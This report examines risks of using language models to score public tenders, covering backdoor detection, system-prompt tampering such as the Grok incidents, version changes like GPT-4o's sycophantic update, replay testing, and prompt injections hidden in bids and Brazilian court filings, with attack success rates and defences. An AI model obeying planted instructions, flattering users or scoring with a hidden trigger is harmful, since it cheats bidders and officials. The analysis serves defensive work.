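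To add a digital signature, the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the holder of the key approved this exact file. This protects against an impostor who uploads an altered copy under the developer's name, but not against an engineer who poisons the training data before the developer signs the result. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several people to authorise each release, with an independent check that the running model matches the approved one. The hash also has to cover the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and any adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model's behaviour. The hash still won't reveal a change to the system prompt, which alters the model's answers without changing the weights.

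An authority that rents a model doesn't have the weights file, so it can't calculate its hash. It has to rely on the supplier, or on something like Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an answer.

### Records of the training data

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who changed it. If the record is complete and accurate, it shows what went into the model, and an investigator who later discovers a trigger can search for its source, but it can't show that the data were harmless. A complete history of training would be hard to keep, because it requires storing huge numbers of intermediate copies of the model, and repeating the same training does not normally give exactly the same weights.

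Filtering poisoned documents out of training data helps less than it seems to. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be a tiny fraction of a leading model's training text. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

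Still, the training data can reveal what conversation with the finished model does not. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of their training conversations for suspicious content. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples that got the highest rating were poisoned. The poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts, though, and a boiler bid scored 74 instead of 70 would look far less suspicious. An authority could have experts rescore a random selection of its old bids, without seeing the original scores, and look for a pattern in the differences.

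### Searching for triggers and looking inside

Microsoft's scanner tries to find a trigger without knowing in advance what it is. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, since poisoned models tend to leak the examples that poisoned them. It then looks for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a model through an API. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion weights, and says the method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response.

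Results are weaker for more varied behaviour. In *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a trigger would surface if a model simply generated text. The backdoor it used reacted to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and that one would not have set off the backdoor. A phrase that adds four points to a score would probably also be hard to find.

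If a search finds a likely trigger, the authority can test it by adding the phrase to a hundred ordinary bids and seeing whether their scores rise. A search that finds nothing proves much less, partly because the trigger may not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which fine-tuning itself set off the backdoor. A downloaded model could then pass every test and change only when the authority trained it on its own tenders, so the authority should repeat the tests after that training.

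Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations as it reads. Simple detectors called probes have detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. They did this without any information about the trigger, although only in models that researchers had built for the purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers, and these only made the models switch language. The paper also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control what the model does next.

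An authority with only API access can ask the model to explain its decisions. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, had models classify texts and justify each answer, then measured whether the justification was grounded in the text. This check detected four common types of backdoor better than the methods they compared it with. It was less reliable when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing explanations. It may also be less reliable in procurement, because a backdoored model can nearly always find something to praise in the bid it favours. For stronger evidence, the authority would need an independent auditor with access to the weights, because the supplier's own staff might have planted the backdoor.

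## Changes to the system prompt or model version

Bid scores can change even when the model's weights are clean and the authority checks their hash every night, because decisions also depend on the system prompt and the software around the model. People change both as part of their ordinary work. Without breaking in, an administrator with a valid password can edit the system prompt, and the supplier can put a newer model behind the same API. After a model change, the authority's software will keep sending cases to the same address and getting answers in the same format.

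### One phrase in the boiler tender

The system prompt in the boiler tender treats a missing certificate as grounds for exclusion. Suppose it also requires an installer's safety certificate to be "valid on the closing date for bids", as the published tender documents do. An administrator changes this to "valid until the last boiler is installed", which will be ten months later. The model now excludes a company with four months left on its certificate, even though the company poses little risk because installers routinely renew these certificates.

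Suppose three more companies bid alongside A and B.

| Company | Price | Quality score | Time left on certificate | Total, original wording | Total, edited wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1.90m | 70 | 7 months | 88.0 | excluded |
| B | €2.00m | 80 | 4 months | 89.0 | excluded |
| C | €2.15m | 84 | 30 months | 86.6 | 90.8 |
| D | €2.05m | 72 | 14 months | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| E | €2.30m | 75 | 22 months | 79.6 | 83.5 |

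Company C now wins, and the ministry pays €150,000 more than it would have paid B. C's price and quality score haven't changed, but its total rises because the formula compares every price with the cheapest remaining bid, and A's €1.9 million bid has been excluded. C ends up with more points than B had under the original wording, so the official who signs sees a clear winner and two exclusions with a sensible reason.

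B has a fair chance of noticing this edit if the ministry explains the exclusion, because B can compare the explanation with the tender documents. An edit that affects only the quality score is harder to spot. For example, an instruction to value experience with coastal buildings would help any company that had worked on the coast, and its rivals would see only slightly lower scores. The administrator could also insert the sentence an hour before the model reads the bids and delete it afterwards, so that anyone who opened the prompt the next morning would find the approved text.

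An administrator acting in good faith might make the certificate rule stricter without realising that the change contradicts the tender documents, and B would still lose the contract.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The best-known examples of such changes come from Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, rather than from a public authority. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's internal policies. Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It was answering normally again after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

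xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got round it. The company did not disclose who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, or how the person had obtained such extensive access. It did announce new controls, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

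This was the second such edit in three months. In February 2025 Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The July fault had a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced it to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code upstream of the chatbot, which unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using. As a result, Grok drew on X users' existing posts, including extremist ones, and published praise of Hitler (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). The update was live for 16 hours. xAI temporarily disabled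 the chatbot on X, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

A line that xAI deliberately added to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend may also have contributed. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the antisemitic posts came after this change. xAI blamed the old instructions in its statement, and the order of events alone can't show how much the new line mattered.

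The controls from May did not prevent the July fault because they covered people who edit the prompt, and the old instructions came back through a code update. Somebody reading the published prompt would probably not have seen those instructions. An authority therefore has to review the complete request its software assembles, including text that other programs add, and not only the system prompt file.

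Grok's faults also came to light quickly because its answers were public and outrageous. Only a few officials and bidders would see that a boiler company had been excluded over a certificate, and the exclusion would look ordinary to them. The invented authority would make only about four awards during a fault as short as Grok's in July, but a quiet change to its prompt could go unnoticed for weeks.

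### The prosecution of AKSHI officials

After the May incident, xAI's management said it wanted to stop employees from making such edits. Its controls would be much less useful in an organisation whose managers were responsible for the edits. A criminal case in Albania shows why an authority should plan for this. The accused include the two most senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, although the case concerns ordinary technology purchases, not an AI system.

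Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) made the case public in December 2025. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that SPAK obtained measures against eight people. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. SPAK suspects both of belonging to a structured criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, and accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group.

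The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors also suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

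By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The two businessmen are accused of illegal competition through violence, unlawful deprivation of liberty, violating equality in tenders, money laundering and taking part in a structured criminal group. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Agasi was arrested in Albania on 26 August.

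As of mid-August, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. A court had ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, though an appeal court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested. Alfa Press' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* (2026) reports that the April seizure order rested on a "reasonable suspicion", which is far short of proof of guilt.

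The latest news of Karçanaj, now the agency's former director, is from 17 November 2026, the day Rama presented his plan for AI in procurement. The High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police on the first and third Tuesday of every month, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). She may not leave the country, and the authorities have seized her passport. She remains under investigation over the tenders.

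Diella's development was not among the tenders that prosecutors say the group rigged, and no source shows that anybody manipulated Diella. Alfa Press, relaying a *New York Times* report, says the accusations have nevertheless raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. This would be technically easy, since one sentence in the system prompt might be enough. The same report quotes a Dr Hoxhaj, who accepts that there are grounds for scepticism but is somewhat reassured that the government has not interfered in the investigation.

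If the allegations are true, several of the usual protections would have failed together. A director and deputy director can give orders to both the administrator who edits a prompt and the colleague who reviews the edit. In the boiler tender, the changed certificate rule would most likely have been discovered through an appeal by Company B, and prosecutors say this group frightened companies into withdrawing appeals. Some of the agency's tenders were state secrets, so outsiders could not have compared the published criteria with the ones the agency applied.

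### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change how its model scores an authority's tenders without knowing that the tenders exist. Each request specifies a model name, which can refer to either a fixed version or the newest one. If it refers to the newest, a new release can suddenly change the scores. An update that improves the model for most customers could still lower a borderline bid's score from 80 to 77.

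Suppliers test new versions before release, but they can miss faults they don't test for. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. A model with this fault might also be too ready to accept a bidder's claims about its boilers, although nobody appears to have tested the faulty version on bids.

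Answers can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers and software that ran Claude in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of these requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company spread work between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline in quality that users reported. In a tender, a fault like this could treat bidders unequally, because within the same minute one bid might go to a working server and another to a faulty one.

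A new version might also do worse work on some subjects without its answers showing it. Suppose it read bids for contentious contracts, such as a detention centre or surveillance cameras, less thoroughly than bids for school boilers. The authority would still get a complete set of scores in the right format. To check, the authority could give the model the same heating bids twice, once for a school and once for a detention centre, and compare the scores.

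### Controls on changes

Version pinning means fixing the exact model version so that it changes only when the authority agrees. The authority's software specifies one dated version in every request, and the contract forbids the supplier from substituting another. If the API reports which version answered, the software can stop when that version isn't the approved one. Pinning would protect an authority from an update like the one to GPT-4o, but it would not have prevented the faults Anthropic described, which arose in the systems that ran the model. The authority also has to trust the supplier to run the version it claims, and can keep a pinned model only until the supplier withdraws it.

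Two-person approval prevents anyone from putting a new prompt or model version into use alone. One official proposes the exact change, a second compares it with the published criteria, and the software loads only changes that both have approved. The software has to enforce this because a review process can be bypassed, as happened at xAI in May 2025. The second official should work for a different organisation, such as the national audit office. Two officials from the same agency offer little protection if they answer to a director who wants the change, or if they are colluding.

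xAI's practice of publishing its prompts gives outsiders something to check. If the boiler prompt were public, Company B could see the new certificate rule before it bid, and either object or renew its certificate early. But publication shows only what the authority says it uses, and the live system may use something else. It also gives a bidder the exact wording for rehearsing on a copy of the model, which until then it would have had to guess.

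An authority can avoid most of this second problem by publishing in two steps. It publishes only a hash of the prompt when it announces the tender, then the prompt itself after the award. Anyone can then calculate the hash and confirm that the authority committed to this text before it saw any bids. If the authority reuses the prompt, companies can still benefit from rehearsing against it before later tenders. The two steps also don't prove that the software sent this prompt to the model, so the authority has to store the full request for every bid.

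### Replaying old cases

An authority can check what a change does by replay testing, which means running a fixed set of old cases through the system before and after the change and comparing the results. This can catch an edited prompt, a new model version or a faulty server, any of which can alter the answers. The test cases have to pass through the same software as real ones, or the test would miss a fault like Grok's in July. The number of cases needed depends on what the authority compares.

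Suppose the authority also uses its model to assess applications for a business grant. It receives 5,000 a year, and the model approves 10% of them. After an update, the authority wants to know whether the approval rate has risen to 12%. The obvious method is to compare applications that the old version handled with different ones that the new version handled. The standard formula gives the number it needs from each version:

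cases per version = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,840

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The middle part measures how much approval rates vary by chance. The formula then divides by the square of the difference, so smaller changes need many more cases. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take almost 15,000 cases per version.

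At 5,000 applications a year, the authority would wait about nine months to collect 3,840 decisions from the new version. By then the new version would have approved about 77 more applications than the old one would have.

Replay is much faster because both versions assess the same applications, so differences between groups of applicants don't affect the comparison. If the update's only effect is to switch 2% of all applications from rejection to approval, about 400 cases are enough for the same 80% chance of detection. In practice, some decisions will also switch by chance because the model's answers vary between runs. If 3% switch to approval and 1% switch to rejection, the authority needs about 780 cases. It can run that many in an afternoon, before the new version decides any real case.

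The overall approval rate is a poor measure of favouritism. Suppose one firm submits 20 of the year's 5,000 applications and would normally get two of them approved. An administrator adds a sentence to the system prompt, and the model now approves all 20. The overall approval rate rises from 10% to 10.36%. The authority would need about 110,000 applications per version, or 22 years' worth, to detect this rise with separate samples. If the edit also makes the model reject 18 good applications from other firms, the rate stays at exactly 10%, and the authority cannot detect the favouritism from the rate however many cases it samples.

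The average is even less useful in tenders, because with five bids and one winner, 20% of bids succeed whether or not the competition is honest.

The authority should therefore look at individual decisions as well as the rate. Anyone who counts approvals by firm would notice a jump from two to 20. But such counts also produce false alarms. With 500 firms and a 5% threshold for each, about 25 will look suspicious by chance, so an unusual count is a reason to read the files, not proof of fraud. A replay report should also list every case whose outcome changed. If ten old bids in the test set had certificates that were due to expire during the work, the edited boiler prompt would exclude all ten, and anyone reading the list would soon see what they had in common.

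A random test set may miss the cases that a change affects. A sample of 400 from the 5,000 grant applications has about a one-in-five chance of including none from the favoured firm. The authority can improve its chances of catching such cases by adding bids close to each limit in the rules and by submitting identical applications under different firms' names. The identical applications can also expose a permanent bias in the weights.

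An insider who knows the test cases can word an edit to the prompt so that it doesn't change their results, and an insider who knows when the tests run can remove the edit beforehand. Somebody outside the agency should therefore choose the cases and mix them in with real ones at unannounced times. That person can also rerun a random sample of real decisions each month with the approved prompt and the pinned model version. A score that moves from 84 to 83 may be due to chance, but a bid that was excluded in March and easily qualifies when rerun needs an explanation. The stored request should show the reason, as long as the agency's administrators can't alter it.

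## Hidden instructions in bids, claims and court filings

Hidden instructions are text planted in a submitted document to steer the model. A bidder can try this without an administrator's password because the model receives the bid in the same request as the system prompt and may follow instructions in either. Anyone else who can send the authority a document can try it too, including a benefit claimant or a party to a lawsuit. Researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker never converses with the model.

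### From the uploaded file to the score

Suppose Company A adds a sentence to its technical description of the school boilers, asking any AI system that evaluates the bid to rate it generously. The company writes the sentence in white type on a white page, so an official who opens the file doesn't see it.

The authority's software processes a page differently from how the official reads it. A PDF file stores characters together with details of how to draw them. Most AI systems extract the characters and largely ignore their colour, size and position, as Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for Brazilian lawyers. Anyone can reproduce the effect by copying all of a PDF's text into a plain text editor, where white type turns black.

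Besides using white type, an attacker can hide instructions in tiny letters, invisible characters, or text placed behind an image or beyond the edge of the page. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, also lists comments, metadata (information about a file that its pages do not show) and images. It includes images because software can extract text from them by optical character recognition (OCR). Running OCR on a picture of the page would leave out white type, but Sagin notes that modern systems rarely use OCR when the file already contains text.

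The software then adds the extracted text to the request. It may label where the bid begins, but the label is also just text, and the model processes the whole request as a single sequence in which any part can affect the answer. Because the model has been trained to follow instructions, a sentence worded like an instruction can make the model more likely to comply, even though the bidder wrote it.

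If the attack works, Company A's quality score might rise from 70 to 73, enough to win the tender. The model writes its reasons in the same answer as the score, and they may well include praise for real features of the boiler. The Brazilian council warns that a summary contaminated by a hidden instruction can still look impartial, and the same is true of an evaluation.

### Why there may be no complete fix

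Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a website, such as the box for a surname, and badly written software runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from whatever the user types, so the database can't run the user's text as a command.

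In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

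David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the engineers' term for a program that can be tricked into using its access rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can fix this flaw in a conventional program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely or less harmful. If an authority can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task.

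This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will never be completely fixed. A model can learn to ignore most planted instructions, but it may still follow some that are worded in ways its developers did not anticipate, whereas a parameterised query gives the same protection against every surname. An authority therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed on the kind of work it does.

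### A test on a municipal assistant

The most relevant measurements come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026), a study from Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. The researchers built an assistant that prepares public aid applications for an official to decide. Red.es, a Spanish public body, has already used generative AI in a similar way, to summarise technical reports in a grant programme before an official validates them.

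The researchers used the rules of three real municipal schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a digitalisation grant for small businesses, and emergency social aid. The assistant read an application and its attachments, then produced a summary, a set of extracted data, a routing decision, a checklist of requirements and a proposal on eligibility. No real applicants or officials took part.

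Each attack started from an application that did not qualify. The researchers left the officially declared facts unchanged and planted text elsewhere in the file. A program without AI worked out the correct result from the declared facts, and an attack counted as a success if the assistant's output differed from that result in the way the attacker wanted. A separate language model judged the less obvious cases. It agreed fairly well with human reviewers, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

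The attacks had six objectives, listed in the table below, and five delivery routes: free text, form fields, the body of an attachment, hidden text or metadata, and table cells. The researchers wrote each combination in five styles, for example as a direct command or as a message from someone in authority. They ran the resulting 150 attacks on four models under five defence conditions, 3,000 runs in total. The models were lighter versions from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral.

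One condition had no defence. The others inserted markers throughout the submitted text, separated it from the instructions, screened it for suspicious content before the model read it, or did all three.

| Attacker's objective | No defence | Markers | Fencing | Screening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
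| Extract internal decision rules | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Obtain an unwarranted eligibility proposal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| All objectives | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Each figure for a single objective comes from 100 attacks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, including the apparent rise to 5% in the eligibility row.

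Without a defence, about one attack in six succeeded, but none changed the eligibility proposal. This is mildly reassuring for an office that handles claims under fixed rules. The study did not test scores, and its result is less reassuring for tenders, because a quality score has no single correct value and Company A needs only three more points.

The researchers also rated the potential harm of each success from 0 to 4, based on what would happen if the official acted on the output. Wrong routing averaged 1, an unwarranted eligibility proposal averaged 3, and false payment details and extracted internal rules both averaged 4. Wrong routing succeeded more often than the last two, but they rank highest when success rates are weighted by harm. This is partly because the scale assigns a 4 to any success involving payment details or internal rules. Still, a false account number can send public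 money to a thief, which is worse than the delay a misrouted file may cause an applicant.

A bidder who wants to rehearse on a copy of the model but lacks the exact system prompt would find extracted rules useful. The assistant's output goes to the official, not the attacker, but if the model repeated its instructions in the reasons for a score, a losing bidder with access to the file could read them.

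Hiding the text made attacks less successful. Across all conditions, 12.5% of attacks in free text and 11.5% of those in attachments worked, but only 4.7% of those in hidden text or metadata did. However, the researchers gave the model a structured record that kept hidden text separate from the main content, not a real PDF. Ordinary text extraction would mix white type with the text around it, so the 4.7% may underestimate how often the trick in the boiler bid would work.

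Most of the few attacks that falsified a summary contained no command. The attacker put a plausible false number in an attachment, such as an income low enough to qualify, and the assistant reported it instead of the income the applicant had declared. Explicit commands to change the record usually failed, or the assistant mentioned the discrepancy. Screening did not change the success rate of attempts to falsify summaries, perhaps because a false number looks like ordinary data. Cisneros-González and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, partly because the judging model tended to overcount successes for this objective.

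The success rate also varied by model, from 1.9% of attacks on the most resistant to 15.1% on the least resistant, counting defended and undefended runs together. Even a 1.9% rate might not deter a company that can test its wording in private. If each new wording had an independent 1.9% chance of working, the company would need about 53 attempts on average to succeed. The study used a fixed set of attacks, so it did not measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting.

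The assistant also made mistakes on legitimate applications. With no defence, it got every required field right in 80.5% of them, and the markers reduced this to 59%. An official used to correcting one file in five may not suspect an attack when another file contains an error.

### Research papers and job applications

Scientists who submit papers and people who apply for jobs have much the same incentive as bidders. *Prompt Injection* (Ben Ammar and Shearman, 2026) mentions controlled studies in which hidden requests for a favourable verdict subverted AI tools for peer review and grant applications. Reviewing a paper means judging its quality, so these studies resemble bid scoring more closely than the municipal eligibility checks do. But the paper gives no success rates to compare with the Spanish ones.

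In recruitment, David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Alston Privacy, a legal blog, says that applicants routinely submit CVs with such hidden commands. This suggests that the technique is widespread, but doesn't show how many applicants get an interview because of it.

Crude commands can also fail. In 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, journalists gave ChatGPT a real motion from a Connecticut lawsuit and asked it to decide the case. The plaintiff had used white 3-point type to hide instructions telling any AI model to agree with the filing. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the journalists asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them.

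This was a single test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. The motion might also have failed without any hidden text. To find out whether an instruction affected a bid's score, an authority would have to score the bid several times with the hidden text and several times without it, because the score may vary by a few points from one run to the next.

### The Brazilian court cases

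The best-documented real attempts come from courts. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, fined lawyers for hiding text in a claim worth R$842,500. The lawyers had used white type to instruct any AI system to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other command. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so they may have been targeting the defendant's software more than the court's. The defendant never responded, so the hidden text did not influence any defence.

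The labour courts' AI tool, Galileu, flagged the text. The regional court that developed Galileu said the tool alerted its user and kept the hidden content out of its own processing, in a statement reprinted in AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026). The judge examined the text before acting on the alert, then imposed a fine of 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, and reported the lawyers to the bar association. According to Sagin, the judge held that the attempt itself was the offence, whether or not it had any effect. The worker still won part of the claim.

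In a second case, in mid-2026, Galileu highlighted only a fragment of a hidden sentence at the end of an appeal. Court staff copied the text into Microsoft Word and found the rest, an instruction to grant every request in the appeal. The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the regional labour court for Bahia, fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the case plus R$30,000. A majority of the judges spared the client, who was not involved. They disregarded the hidden sentence and awarded the client overtime pay on the ordinary evidence.

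PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports a third case, in the state of Paraíba, where an appeal judge refused in June to suspend fines totalling R$32,800.

*Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (RedeTV!, 2026) reports that the television programme *Fantástico* had counted 83 cases of hidden instructions in Brazilian courts by November 2026. There may be many more, because the count includes only attempts that somebody noticed, and Sagin found little public evidence that the courts' AI tools generally checked for hidden text automatically.

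Two of the cases reached the Supreme Court. In the later one, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 in a case about the attempted coup of 8 January 2023, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026), published on 1 October. RedeTV! says that small type at the top of the petition told the software to refuse all commands from GPT, which might have blocked an analysis of the document rather than slanted it. The lawyer denies knowing about the text and has appealed. An authority could face the same dispute over a bid, since a company may copy material from a subcontractor without checking it for invisible text.

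### A sanction in a court that did not use AI to read filings

The motion that 404 Media tested led to a sanction, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, was suing a medical company in the Connecticut Superior Court. Someone at the court noticed unusual white space in two filings and found the instructions. They asked for agreement and also told any AI system to treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error.

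Judge Walter Spader Jr. issued the decision on 6 August 2026. In *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, Berman (2026) quotes the judge as writing that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling. Spader did use AI to translate a Brazilian ruling and check legal authorities while preparing the decision.

The plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems, but kept hiding jokes in filings after a warning. Spader did not believe the explanation and withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, though the lawsuit can continue on paper. Alston Privacy expects the switch to paper to prevent further attempts, but the plaintiff told 404 Media that pale text on a printed page could still be picked up when the court scans it.

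The plaintiff only suspected that the court was using AI. But when a government announces that AI will evaluate bids, as Albania's has, bidders know there will be a model they could try to influence.

### Whether bidders have tried it

The confirmed cases described here all come from courts, and none involves a public tender. Bidders may be hiding instructions too, but their attempts are less likely to be discovered or made public. Courts publish many of their decisions, and the opposing side receives a copy of each filing and has reason to examine it. In a tender, rivals may never see the original file, and an authority that finds hidden text might exclude the bid without announcing why.

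A fine like the one in Parauapebas would deter bidders only if the authority caught enough of them. Suppose Company A would earn €200,000 from the €2 million boiler contract but would not win it honestly. Suppose also that a hidden instruction wins the contract one time in six if nobody notices it, which is the overall success rate from the undefended municipal test and is used here only for illustration. If the authority excludes any bidder it catches and fines it 10% of the contract's value, also €200,000, cheating loses money on average once the authority catches more than one attempt in seven. An authority that rarely looks for hidden text would need a heavier penalty, such as a long ban from public contracts.

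### Persuasive text that hides nothing

The courts punished people for concealing text from human readers. Spader wrote that the plaintiff was free to address the possible use of AI in visible text. A rule based on concealment is fairly easy to apply to a secret command, but the Supreme Court's first case was less clear.

Macia (2026) reported on that case in September in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. A lawyer had twice hidden the same passage of more than 400 words, which argued for the client and suggested the outcome. Much of it might have passed for ordinary legal argument if it had been in black type. The lawyer admitted hiding it and called this an improper measure, taken in distress because the lower courts had not examined the client's argument. Justices Cristiano Zanin and Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, although Zanin said he did not use AI in his analysis.

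A bidder can also mislead the model with visible text, as in the municipal test. If one page of a bid gives the boiler's efficiency as 98% but the certificate shows 92%, the model might use the higher figure. The company has made a false statement, and an authority can treat it as one whether it misled a person or a model.

Company A could test several accurate descriptions of its boiler on a copy of the model and submit the one that scores best, without hiding or misstating anything. Companies already tailor their bids to human evaluators, and no rule clearly forbids them from doing the same for a model. Even if an authority banned all text addressed to an AI system, the description would comply.

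None of the studies or court cases shows how much such tuning would raise a bid's score. The visible attacks in the municipal test used planted instructions or false values, so their success rates do not apply to truthful text. An official comparing the original and tuned descriptions would find the same boiler and guarantee in both and have no obvious reason to reject either.

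## Defences against hidden instructions

An authority can defend itself at every stage from when a bid is uploaded to when it is scored. It can clean the file, search it for hidden text, or make the model less likely to follow instructions in the file. It can also limit the damage if the model follows them anyway.

### Converting the file to visible text

The authority can keep Company A's white sentence from the model by turning each page of the bid into a picture, running OCR on it, and giving the model only the resulting text. This removes any text that isn't visible on the page, so the authority doesn't need to know how the bidder hid it.

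The authority must not also send the model the original file, because checking a file with one program doesn't show what another will read. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that ChatGPT could read text outside the page area that a common extraction program missed. OCR can also pick up text that a person wouldn't see. The OCR software Murray used could read letters almost exactly the colour of the page, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas before running OCR.

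The main drawback is OCR errors. In Murray's tests, some came from letters outside the English alphabet, and Albanian uses ë and ç throughout. A misread digit in a price could decide a tender, so the authority should take prices from a web form instead.

The conversion does not remove visible commands or false figures. This gap is serious because visible attacks worked more often than hidden ones in the municipal test by Cisneros-González and colleagues.

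### Searching for hidden text

Conversion removes the white sentence, but the authority needs to know that the sentence was there if it wants to exclude the bidder. A detector can compare the text that software extracts from a file with the text a person can see.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages that resemble ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". It then makes a picture of that part of the page, runs OCR on it, and flags the passage if its words are missing from the picture. The tool found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents Murray made for the test and in all 113 real ones, mostly CVs and research papers. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers (0.09%) and took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

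The perfect result on real documents is probably too favourable, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for phrases much like the ones on the tool's list. A hidden sentence about Company A's long experience with coastal schools would not resemble any of those phrases.

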